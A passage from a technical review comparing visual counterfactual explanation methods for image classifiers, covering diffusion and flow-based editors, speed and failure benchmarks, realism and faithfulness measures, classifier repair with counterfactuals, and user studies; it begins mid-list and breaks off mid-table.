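2. The method adjusts the background's code and fine-tunes the decoder until the rest of the photograph comes out almost unchanged.
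3. Stable Diffusion adds a little noise to the code and removes it again, using 5 of its usual 50 steps and a prompt that names the target class.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the classifier's cross-entropy loss with respect to the code from before the noise. The method sets this gradient to zero outside the editable region and updates the code with Adam.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

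Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one. Pruning only sets some entries to zero, so the dot product of the two gradients equals the squared length of the pruned one, which is positive unless every remaining entry is zero. A small enough step therefore still lowers the loss, but the search may not reach the target class. In a test on 100 images, all reached it with a threshold of 0.5, but only 95 did with a threshold of 0.7, which leaves a smaller region to edit.

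On ImageNet, the test was to turn zebras into sorrel horses and the reverse. ECED changed a ResNet-50's answer in 98.5 per cent of cases, with an FID of 63.1 (lower is better). The better of two versions of ACE, the method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, changed it in 81 per cent of cases, with an FID of 67.7. On faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, one version of ACE had the better FID, but ECED changed fewer unrelated attributes.

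### Scoring what changed

Goldwasser and Hooker treat the search as an adversarial attack on the latent code. Like Dombrowski and colleagues, they follow the classifier's gradient without a distance term until the target probability reaches a chosen value. They use a VAE for MNIST and a GAN (StyleGAN3) for CelebA, and propose latent diffusion models for future work. Farid and colleagues' failed descent suggests that such a model's decoder would not be enough by itself.

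The new part is a set of scores that describe each counterfactual. For every labelled attribute a, such as makeup or glasses, a simple model ga predicts whether the image has it. The score is the change in that prediction:

score of a = ga(x') − ga(x)

Logistic regression on the latent codes of 10,000 CelebA faces was enough to train these models. The scores, averaged over 100 counterfactuals, linked the answer "young" to makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

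The scores measure how the face changed, which may differ from what the classifier used. If the generator tends to add makeup whenever it makes a face younger, makeup will score highly even for a classifier that ignores it. The scores also depend on the available labels. In one counterfactual for a gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but no score reflected this because CelebA has no label for hair length.

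Goldwasser and Hooker wanted a method that is easy to implement, and they did not benchmark it against many others. In one of their MNIST examples, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and reconstruction error raised the probability of a 6 from 0.15 to 0.27 before the search had changed anything.

### A flow that needs only the classifier's labels

LeapFactual, the flow method by Cao and colleagues, does not descend on the classifier's loss at all. It uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict a velocity instead of noise. Training draws a straight line from random noise z0 to the code z1 of a real image:

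zt = (1 − t) · z0 + t · z1

The velocity along this line is z1 − z0, and the network learns to predict it from zt and t. Following the predicted velocities forwards turns noise into an image's code, and following them backwards does the reverse.

In LeapFactual, the network also receives the label that the classifier gave the image. A *leap* then has two parts:

1. *Lifting* follows the flow backwards with the current label. Because the network receives the label separately, the resulting noise should contain only the remaining information, such as a person's handwriting.
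2. *Landing* follows the flow forwards with the target label, which puts the new class into the same handwriting.

A full leap can change the image too much, so LeapFactual shortens both parts and repeats the leap until the classifier's label changes. It can then add leaps with a slightly longer landing, which move the image deeper into the target class.

The search needs no gradient from the classifier, so it could also explain a human annotator's decisions. Cao and colleagues tested this using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of a human annotator to label faces as smiling or not. Twenty leaps produced the target label for 99.3 per cent of 1,024 faces. The flow learns from the classifier's labels, so a new classifier requires a new flow.

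The extra leaps made the counterfactuals more useful as training data. A galaxy classifier trained on a fifth of the available images was 81.1 per cent accurate. Adding counterfactuals that stopped as soon as the label changed lowered its accuracy to 79.7 per cent. Adding those with extra leaps instead raised it to 82.4 per cent. A classifier trained on all the real images reached 85.3 per cent.

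### Faster methods in 2026

Three 2026 methods from an overlapping group of researchers follow the classifier's gradient. *MaskDiME* uses that gradient to recalculate the editable region at every denoising step. With a fixed region, the edits were either too broad or too concentrated, and in one case they distorted the corner of a person's mouth.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise level constant during the search. It uses a mixture of 60 per cent image and 40 per cent noise, from which a separate network predicts the clean image in one step. It then adjusts the noisy image using the gradient of the classifier's loss, with penalties for unnecessary changes. The search stops at a target probability of 0.85 or after 15 updates. FiRe made 1,000 face counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. Each dataset needs its own clean-image network, which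 took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use an existing latent flow model and need no further training. They start from a mixture of 60 per cent code and 40 per cent noise and take 20 steps. Let v be the flow's velocity and u the direction that lowers the classifier's loss. If the angle between them exceeds 90°, part of u works against the flow. CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

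û = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥, with β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, but at most 1

CLEAR keeps 65 per cent of the parallel part at 100°, for example, and none at 120° or more. It also limits the edit to the region that a heatmap marks as important for the target class, and copies the original pixels everywhere else.

On average, CLEAR kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part, so most conflicts were mild. The filter still made a clear difference when changing smiles, the only task on which the researchers measured its effect. Keeping the opposing part in full raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing it entirely lowered the flip rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent.

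The table gives the results that the CLEAR and FiRe papers report for smiles on CelebA-HQ and for changes between zebra and sorrel on ImageNet. It includes RCSB, an earlier method that limits edits to a fixed region.

| Method | FID, smiles | FID, zebra and sorrel | Flip rate, zebra and sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | not reported | 33.1 | 57.8% |
| LDCE, text, filter | 13.6 | 82.4 | 81.0% |
| ECED | 7.6 | 63.1 | 98.5% |
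| RCSB | 3.0 | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 2.0 | not reported | not reported |
| CLEAR | 2.2 | 24.3 | 99.9% |

FiRe and CLEAR perform best on smiles. CLEAR also has the highest flip rate on ImageNet, but RCSB's images have a much better FID there. Small differences mean little because the figures come from different experiments. For example, Luu and colleagues measured an FID of 124.9 for DVCE on the same pair of classes, using a different classifier and larger images.

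Part of the improvement in FID comes from leaving more of the photograph unchanged. In a test of FiRe's components, limiting the edit to a region lowered the FID from 19.1 to 4.0. sFID, a variant that compares the counterfactuals with photographs other than their own originals, fell only from 30.2 to 24.3.

### How much of the picture comes from the generator?

A diffusion model can draw a convincing zebra with little guidance from a classifier. An accurate classifier is likely to label the image a zebra, whichever features it uses. A realistic image that gets the target label may therefore reveal little about the classifier.

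Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all the class features would come from the classifier. CLEAR's ImageNet generator was trained with labels, but the search doesn't give it any. The generator therefore has no target class, but it might still turn a few stripes into a complete zebra.

Schrodi and colleagues concede that LDCE's filter can suppress part of the classifier's signal, but they argue that it cannot add features, whereas DVCE's robust classifier can. They recommend generating several counterfactuals from different noise, because a feature missing from one may appear in another. This won't help if the filter rejects the feature every time. For example, some classifiers associated watermarks with Granny Smith apples. If the diffusion model has not learned the same association, the filter would probably remove the watermark, which is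 the feature the user needs to see.

Luu and colleagues also object that robust classifiers obscure the contribution of the classifier under study. The same objection applies to their method, because its prompt names the target class. They use only a few denoising steps, which limits what the prompt can change. They ran Score-CAM on some finished images, and the heatmaps highlighted the new features. This suggests the classifier responds to those features, but the features could still have come from the prompt. Running the method without the classifier's gradient would show how much the prompt contributes.

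LeapFactual has a related weakness. Its flow learns what images with a given label look like, including features that are only correlated with the label. If most of the faces that a classifier labels blond are women, the flow may make a face more feminine even if the classifier's output depends only on the hair.

The most convincing reply is to test the suggested feature separately. LDCE's counterfactuals suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassified young bald eagles as kites because the young birds lack the adults' white heads. Schrodi and colleagues collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier misclassified 88 per cent of them. This is stronger evidence of the error than of its cause, because young eagles also differ from adults in other ways. Retraining the classifier's last layer with half of the photographs reduced the error rate on the other half by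 40 per cent.

They also directly tested whether a different classifier associated glasses with old age, as their counterfactuals had suggested. Liu and colleagues' work on glasses and age lacked such a test. They used a separate editing model to add glasses to young people or remove them from old people, 100 people in all. Adding glasses shifted the classifier's output by 7.6 per cent towards "old", and removing them shifted it by 8.7 per cent towards "young".

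## How the methods compare in speed, distance and failure rate

In their 2022 preprint, Theobald and colleagues called gradient-based methods simple and fast because they can use deep-learning software that runs on GPUs (graphics processing units). They contrasted these methods with the prototype method and the l_p search, but gave no timings for either. In the 2024 paper, they dropped this comparison and claimed only that Clarity is about ten times faster than REVISE.

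The other two methods also follow gradients and can run on GPUs, so any difference in speed must come from the number of steps, the amount of computation per step, or the software.

### What a GPU can speed up

A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. This speeds up neural networks because the multiplications and additions within a layer mostly don't depend on one another. Both the forward pass, which gives the class probabilities, and the backward pass, which gives the gradient, run faster. A single MNIST digit leaves most of a GPU idle, so processing a hundred digits together in a *batch* may take hardly longer than processing one.

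The steps of a single search must still run in order, because each gradient depends on the image from the previous step. If a step takes 5 milliseconds, 500 steps take 2.5 seconds, however many processors are free. Batching helps when explaining thousands of images but doesn't shorten the wait for a single explanation. That wait matters because, as Schut and colleagues point out, people often want explanations while using an application.

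The l_p search consists of five independent runs of 75 steps each. A GPU with enough memory can do the runs in parallel, so the user waits for only 75 consecutive steps.

### Steps and work per step

The table compares the searches by speed, distance and failure rate. The figures are for MNIST, except those for the l_p search, which Boreiko and colleagues ran on larger images.

| Method | Steps | Networks used in each step |
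|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | up to 500 | one classifier |
| Schut and colleagues | at least 190 on average | 50 classifiers |
| DeDUCE | up to 700 | one classifier, plus the class density |
| REVISE | up to 10,000 | decoder and one classifier |
| Clarity | until the target probability exceeds 0.99 | several classifiers of about 700 weights each |
| Prototype method, full loss | 497 on average | one classifier and an autoencoder |
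| l_p ball | 5 × 75 | one classifier |

Theobald and colleagues attribute Clarity's tenfold gain to this reduction in computation per step, but they published no measured times. In the CelebA comparison by Lenkiewicz and colleagues, Clarity took more than twice as long as REVISE. A search can still be slow if it needs many steps, so the tenfold gain may not carry over to other set-ups.

The timings from Van Looveren and Klaise are direct evidence against the speed claim. Their plain loss, without an autoencoder or prototype, took 13.06 seconds per digit, while the full prototype loss took 2.31. The extra terms nearly doubled the time per step, from 2.5 to 4.6 milliseconds, but cut the number of steps by about 90%. However, a user who already knew a good weight for the prediction term would avoid most of the plain search's steps.

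### The DeDUCE benchmark

Höltgen and colleagues compared four methods on five sets of 100 MNIST test images. They tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, which made 4,500 searches per method. They used Tesla T4 GPUs and processed one image at a time when measuring speed. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Time (s) | L0 distance | L1 distance | AnoGAN score | Failures |
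|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDUCE | 2.99 | 21.2 | 10.7 | 22.5 | 0.0% |
| JSMA | 1.01 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 23.9 | 3.1% |
| Prototype method | 109.86 | 155.4 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 0.1% |
| REVISE | 46.66 | 752.5 | 53.9 | 20.1 | 26.8% |

Being gradient-based is a poor guide to a method's speed. DeDUCE and REVISE are both gradient-based. DeDUCE was 37 times faster than the prototype method, which fits the speed claim, but REVISE was 16 times slower than DeDUCE.

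The prototype software could not process images in batches. Timing every method on single images made the comparison fairer, but the other methods would gain a further advantage with thousands of images. That advantage would come from the software, not the prototype loss.

The distances favour methods that change one pixel at a time. REVISE changed 752 of the 784 pixels on average because its decoder redraws the whole image, and L0 counts even an invisible difference as a change. The distances and realism scores exclude every image-target pair on which any of the four methods failed. REVISE alone failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, and those were probably the harder ones. Their exclusion may be why DeDUCE's L1 distance is lower here than the 12.3 in its own ablation.

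REVISE's failure rate depends heavily on λ. The 26.8 per cent is for λ = 1, the value Höltgen and colleagues chose. When they tried 0.1, the failure rate was between 12 and 16 per cent, but the images moved too far from the originals to be useful. With λ at 10, more than 75 per cent of the searches failed. More steps would probably not have helped much, since fewer than 5 per cent of the searches at λ = 1 ended after step 4,000 of the permitted 10,000. Theobald and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for REVISE on MNIST and found that it did not converge with higher values.

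The prototype method's failure rate of 0.1 per cent understates how often it fails, because the figure counts only searches that returned no image. The images it did return had an average target probability of 0.42, with many values close to 0 or 1. At least 16 per cent of them must therefore have had a target probability of 0.5 or less, and DeDUCE would have continued searching in those cases.

### The AnoGAN score

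Höltgen and colleagues measured realism with AnoGAN, a method for detecting unusual images. It searches the latent space of a GAN for the image most like the one under test, and the difference that remains is the score:

score = minimum over z of ‖G(z) − x'‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖D(G(z)) − D(x')‖₁

G is the generator, and D gives the activations in a late layer of the discriminator. A GAN trained on digits should reproduce a realistic digit closely, but not a strange one. Real MNIST digits scored 15.4 on average, so all four methods produced images that were less realistic than the originals by this measure.

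As a check, they tested whether AnoGAN scores real digits better than other pictures. It scored a digit better than an EMNIST character 91 per cent of the time, and better than a picture of clothing 99.8 per cent of the time. Both tasks are easier than spotting a slightly damaged digit.

AnoGAN also gives better scores to images made by a VAE. When Höltgen and colleagues passed real digits through REVISE's VAE without changing the class, the score improved from 15.4 to 14.6. REVISE's lead in the table may therefore come partly from its VAE. The prototype method may benefit as well, because its loss rewards images that an autoencoder can reproduce. DeDUCE and the prototype method did not differ significantly in realism.

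### Counterfactuals without a search for each image

The largest gains in speed come from avoiding gradient descent. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses an invertible neural network, which works like a normalizing flow, as the classifier. Each class has a mean in the latent space, and the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

To change an image from class p to class q, ECINN computes

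x' = f⁻¹( f(x) + α · (mq − mp) )

Here f turns an image into a code, and mp is the average code of the training images that the network assigns to class p. Averaging should cancel features that vary within a class, such as slant and stroke thickness, and leave only what distinguishes one class from another.

An exact formula gives the value of α that reaches the border between the two classes. Suppose the code is a single number, the class means are 0 and 10, and the original code is 1. With α = 0.4, the code moves to 5, which is equally far from both means. For a more convincing image, ECINN then raises α by four fifths of the difference between its current value and 1. In this example, α rises to 0.88 and the code moves to 9.8.

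ECINN needs one run of the network forwards and one backwards for each counterfactual. Hvilshøj and colleagues measured 0.0025 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 16.85 seconds for the prototype method and 21.64 for a plain search like that of Wachter and colleagues. They ran all three on one GPU without batches. ECINN also has to average the codes of the training images once, which takes about five seconds.

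ECINN was also tested on a dataset with a known answer. MNIST images were given random labels, and each label was marked with one white pixel near the top left corner, so the digit no longer mattered. ECINN's counterfactuals moved the white pixel and left the digit unchanged.

ECINN's main limitation, which Clarity shares, is that it can explain only its own type of classifier. Training an invertible classifier also means trading off accuracy against image quality. On faces, some of ECINN's counterfactuals had visible flaws, and it had trouble opening and closing mouths.

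Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the existing classifier and train a generator to produce counterfactuals directly. The generator receives the image, the classifier's current answer and the target answer. It is trained to produce images that get the target answer, look realistic and stay close to the original. It is also trained to turn each counterfactual back into the original, which discourages unrelated changes. After training, it can produce a batch of counterfactuals in one forward pass.

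On CelebA faces of 128 by 128 pixels, this generator's images had an FID of 5.8, compared with 96.6 for an earlier generator of the same kind. Van Looveren and colleagues compared the newer generator with the prototype method only on heart recordings, where the prototype method made smaller changes but its results still resembled the original class.

A direct generator replaces the search for each image with training done in advance. If training took ten hours and an ordinary search took three seconds, the generator would save time only after 12,000 images. Each new classifier would require training a new generator.

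### A search without gradients

Even when a search is necessary, gradient descent may not be the fastest way to do it. Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, search a generative model's latent space by imitating evolution:

1. Draw 50 random codes, decode them and classify the images.
2. Keep the ten codes whose class probabilities are closest to the desired ones.
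3. Make two altered copies of each by adding random noise, plus part of the change that produced the code.
4. Classify the copies, keep the best ten codes overall, and repeat until all ten are good enough.

They tested this on a classifier of facial expressions, with 1,000 runs per method.

| Search | Runs that converged | Average classifier calls | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 |
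| Evolutionary search with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 |

The evolutionary search was 31 times faster, although it made only 30 per cent fewer calls. Most of the gain came from the time per call, which fell from about 10 milliseconds to 0.5. Barbalau and colleagues explain that their search can classify a batch of codes together and needs no backward pass. It therefore benefited more from the GPU than the gradient-based search did.

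However, the task was easier than finding a counterfactual. Any typical image of the class would do, so the search could start anywhere and did not have to stay close to an original. Gradient descent can also run from many starting points in a batch, which would remove part of its disadvantage.

### How hard is it to find the closest counterfactual?

These benchmarks measure the distance to the counterfactuals that the searches found, and closer ones may exist. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proven results on how hard it is to find the closest one. For networks with ReLU units, a common type, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every case would prove that P = NP, which most researchers think is false.

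The problem is easy for a single linear classifier but NP-complete for an ensemble of them, so combining even simple classifiers can make an exact search much harder.

Artelt and colleagues also prove that approximation is hard. They use the objective from Wachter and colleagues and a network with one hidden layer and n units. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible value, for any polynomial p. The proof shows that such an algorithm could also solve 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once.

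These new theorems apply to inputs that are either 0 or 1, and Artelt and colleagues leave continuous inputs open. The theorems concern the worst case, so a search on a typical image classifier may be much easier. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a good enough counterfactual instead of the best one. A failed search does not prove that no counterfactual exists nearby.

### Five implementations and every target class

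In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five published implementations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine classifiers and tried to change 100 images to every possible target class.

Two of the implementations, a plain pixel search and the prototype method, come from Seldon's library. The other three use a GAN. Min-Edit searches for a latent code whose generated image the classifier assigns to the target class, and C-Min-Edit adds a distance penalty. PIECE identifies features of the original that would be unusual in the target class, changes them to more typical values, and searches for an image that matches the changed features. The times below are averages over all searches, including failures.

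| Method | Success, MNIST | At least one target reached, MNIST | Time, MNIST (s) | Success, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 60.6% | 76.6% | 54.7 | 91.7% | 108.0 |
| Prototype method | 67.2% | 100% | 111.4 | 65.8% | 298.6 |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 19.4 | 98.5% | 6.8 |
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 33.8 | 99.3% | 10.6 |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 28.5 | 75.5% | 16.9 |

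The failure rate depends heavily on the target class. On MNIST, the prototype method reached at least one target for every image, but only two thirds of all the targets. An evaluation that counted only the easiest target for each image would not show this weakness. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57 per cent of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9 per cent.

Some failures were timeouts, which a longer search might have avoided. When Kareem and colleagues excluded these, PIECE's success rate rose to 78 per cent for changing a 4 into a 9 and to 17 per cent for changing a 7 into a 6. They attribute the remaining failures to settings that restrict the search too much and to bugs in the code. The plain search's result on MNIST is also misleading, because the search failed almost every time on one classifier converted from another software format.

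Their timings can be compared with the two earlier tests of a plain search and the prototype method on MNIST.

| Test | Plain search (s) | Prototype method (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues | 21.6 | 16.9 |
| Kareem and colleagues | 54.7 | 111.4 |

The prototype method was faster in two of the three tests and slower in the third. Its time varied by a factor of almost 50 on the same dataset. The classifiers, hardware, settings and rules for when timing stops evidently matter as much as the choice of method. These results do not support a general claim that plain gradient descent is faster.

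Kareem and colleagues also found almost no correlation between two measures of realism. One, IM1, uses autoencoders, and the other is based on an image's structural similarity to training images of the target class. The correlation was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10.

A third measure, *Moran's I*, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. It is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels are alike and close to 0 for random noise. On MNIST, the prototype method had the best average IM1 of the five methods but the worst Moran's I, 0.50 compared with about 0.7 for the others. One of its images contained a checkerboard pattern, which lowers Moran's I. The prototype method could therefore rank first or last for realism, depending on the measure used.

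## Whether the images explain the classifier

Even a reliable realism score could not show whether a counterfactual explains the classifier. It is easy to confuse whether the answer changed, whether the image looks real, and whether the change is *faithful*, meaning that it shows what the classifier relies on. Running the classifier again shows whether the answer changed, and a person can judge realism by eye. Faithfulness is harder to check because the picture alone doesn't contain the necessary information.

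Suppose a hair-colour classifier computes p(blond) = sigmoid(10·(h − 0.5)), where h is the brightness of the hair from 0 to 1, so makeup has no effect on its output. A generator has learned from photographs in which blond people usually wear makeup, so one number in its code, z, controls both. Hair brightness is z, and the amount of makeup is 0.8·z. Raising z from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the probability of "blond" from 0.05 to 0.95 and produces a realistic face. It also raises the makeup from 0.16 to 0.64, so a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier uses makeup. Adding the same makeup without changing the hair would leave the probability at 0.05.

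*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with street scenes. Stable Diffusion may add a blob that resembles a bus, and the viewer can't tell whether the classifier recognised a bus or reacted to some other change in the pixels.

Altmeyer and colleagues also tried the plain pixel search and REVISE on the 9 that Schut et al.'s method had turned into an adversarial-looking 7. The pixel search hardly changed the image, while REVISE produced a much more convincing 7. The network was very confident that all three results were 7s, so we cannot use its answer to judge which image best explains the network.

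One proposed measure of faithfulness compares a counterfactual with samples of what the classifier has learned about the target class. Each sample starts as random noise, and repeated steps raise the classifier's score for the class while adding a little fresh noise. The counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from these samples.

This measure could give the same counterfactual different unfaithfulness scores for two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from image to image, it changes the path of the samples. A more direct test is to plant a known bias in a classifier and see whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

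### The case against image quality and small distances

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that most methods focus too narrowly on realistic images and small changes. High image quality is the goal of photo editing, whereas a counterfactual is supposed to reveal how a classifier works. They therefore prefer a poor image that clearly shows the feature the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't.

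They object to favoring small distances when an image is near a class border. If a classifier is almost undecided between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to a combination of unrelated pixels may be enough to change its answer. Clearly changing only the mouth would move the image further from the original but tell the viewer more.

In place of these two goals, they adapt three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explanations of expert systems:

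- *Fidelity* requires a plausible change to which the classifier responds strongly. Staying on the data manifold is not enough, because realistic images can also exploit small local errors in the classifier.
- *Understandability* requires the counterfactual to change only a few meaningful features.
- *Sufficiency* requires several different counterfactuals for an image if the classifier relies on several features.

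Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), works as follows:

1. Train a second network to copy the classifier's answers, using adversarial noise, blended images and softened labels so that the copy has smoother gradients.
2. Add noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model.
3. Backpropagate the copy's output through the denoising steps and move the image against this gradient.
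4. Restore the original pixels in parts of the image to keep the change sparse, and block changes that an earlier counterfactual for this image already used.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's answer changes, then start again for the next counterfactual.

SCE uses the original classifier to determine when to stop changing the image, but it follows the copy's gradient to choose the direction of change. Farid and colleagues' objection to DVCE's robust classifier therefore also applies to SCE, though less strongly, because SCE trains the copy to imitate the original classifier.

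### Planted biases

Bender and colleagues tested SCE on classifiers with known shortcuts. In one dataset, they added a copyright tag to CelebA photographs so that it usually accompanied a smile. In another, called Square, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background nearly always predicted the answer. The third used tissue images from Camelyon17, in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

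They compared SCE with three other diffusion methods: ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME. To detect adversarial changes, they trained another copy of each classifier and counted how many successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's answer. The table lists these as "confirmed".

The *gain* measures how much the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. It is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear after retraining, measured on test images without the planted correlation. For example, if accuracy rises from 50 to 85 per cent, the gain is 35/50, or 70 per cent. All the figures are for a ResNet-18.

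| Shortcut | Method | Flip rate | Confirmed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Background | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| Background | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
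| Background | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| Hospital | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Hospital | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME had the highest flip rate on the hospital data, but retraining with its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a method explains the classifier.

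On the Square data, a distance penalty can also produce misleading counterfactuals. If the square covers 64 of an image's 4,096 pixels, changing the background has 63 times the L1 distance of changing the square by the same amount. A search that penalises distance will therefore tend to change the square, even when the classifier relies on the background. Bender and colleagues compared how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the background dominated the classifier's answer. The ratio was 0 per cent for DiME, 7 for FastDiME, 37 for ACE and 104 for SCE, where 100 would be a perfect match.

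The confirmation test may favour SCE, because SCE also searches with a copy of the classifier. The gain doesn't have this problem, and SCE had the highest gain on all three datasets. With a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-18 on the copyright-tag data, SCE's gain fell to 30.9 per cent, still higher than ACE's 16.0. But on ordinary smile photographs without a tag, ACE had a higher flip rate than SCE (99 against 81 per cent) and more confirmed counterfactuals (98 against 93).

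When SCE's components were removed one at a time on the Square data, the flip rate fell to 2 per cent without the smooth copy. The gain fell from 93.4 per cent to 32.8 without the diffusion model and to 68.7 without the sparsity steps. Blocking earlier changes made the counterfactuals much more diverse but raised the gain by only 3.5 points, perhaps because this classifier had just one main shortcut to reveal.

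### Repairing a classifier with counterfactuals

The gain comes from *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared it with four other ways to repair biased classifiers. They generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image and asked an expert which class each one showed. If the expert still saw the original class, the counterfactual was "false", and they added it to the training data with its original label. They then retrained the classifier's last layer.

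For example, a search for "smiling" may make a watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. Adding this image to the training data with the label "not smiling" teaches the classifier that the watermark doesn't indicate a smile.

Each dataset, except a set of ovarian follicle images, had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the main version, the shortcut matched the class in 98 per cent of these images. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that relies only on the shortcut scores about 50 per cent. The follicle data have a natural shortcut, because mature follicles tend to be larger.

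| Data | Before repair | Best other method | Counterfactual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Delzer and Bender also tested a second version of each of the first four datasets, with the shortcut distributed unevenly between the classes. Counterfactual repair came first in six of the nine tests overall. It failed on the uneven version of Camelyon17, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

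In both papers, the "expert" was a simulation. Delzer and Bender used a classifier trained on unbiased data as the expert, which gave their method knowledge that the other methods lacked, although the other methods received labels showing which images contained the shortcut. The experiments show that the counterfactuals contain usable information about the classifier's faults, but not that a person would notice it. The two papers are also not independent, since Bender worked on both.

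### How people edit misclassified images

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer-science students to make counterfactuals for 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. For each digit, the students saw the network's label and the correct one, then drew or erased pixels to help the network label the image correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes.

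Delaney and colleagues compared the students' edits with counterfactuals from REVISE and three pixel-based methods: the plain pixel search, the method by Dhurandhar and colleagues, and the prototype method. The students changed the images significantly more than the pixel-based methods did. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but still larger than those three methods made. REVISE's changes were larger than the students' by L1 distance and about the same by L2.

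These distances probably understate how much individual students changed each digit. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edits of a digit before measuring, and the average image can't be further from the original than the edits are on average.

The students' larger changes produced clearer digits. The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for their edits, between 0.59 and 0.66 for the pixel-based methods, and 0.33 for REVISE. The students' digits were also more like typical examples of the correct class, as measured by the network's gradients.

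In a pilot with five people and 30 doodles, participants added rotor blades to correct a helicopter that the network had classified as a mushroom. The pixel-based methods made small, hard-to-see changes, and REVISE found no counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for small differences in meaningful features rather than in pixels, and aim for a typical member of the new class. This contradicts the common assumption that the closest image is the most natural explanation.

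However, the students did not know why the network had made its mistakes. Their edits show what people think a clear 5 looks like, which may have little to do with what the network relies on. Asking them to "help the program" may also have encouraged large, obvious changes. The study is good evidence against pixel distance as a measure of what people find natural, but it doesn't test whether people learn more about a classifier from larger changes.

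### Do people understand the classifier better?

Few researchers have tested whether the images explain the classifier. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey which found that about 7 per cent of papers on counterfactual methods compared alternative methods in user studies. Two of the image studies they discuss found no clear benefit. Goyal and colleagues tested 26 people, who were 77.8 per cent accurate with counterfactual explanations and 71.1 per cent accurate with no explanation, but the difference was not significant. In a study of doodles by Cai and colleagues, with 1,150 participants, examples from the same class improved people's understanding of the system, but contrasting examples from other classes did not.

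The most careful test with a known answer is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022). They created artificial images of two kinds of block animal that differ in leg position. Colour and block shape also partly predicted the class, while background and posture were unrelated to it. Participants had to decide which of these five attributes mattered to a classifier trained on the images.

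Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 people, of whom 192 gave usable answers. One group saw ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, and another saw counterfactuals. The classifier was an invertible network, as in ECINN, so no separate generator could add features. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Attribute | Relevant | Sorted images | Counterfactuals |
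|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100% |
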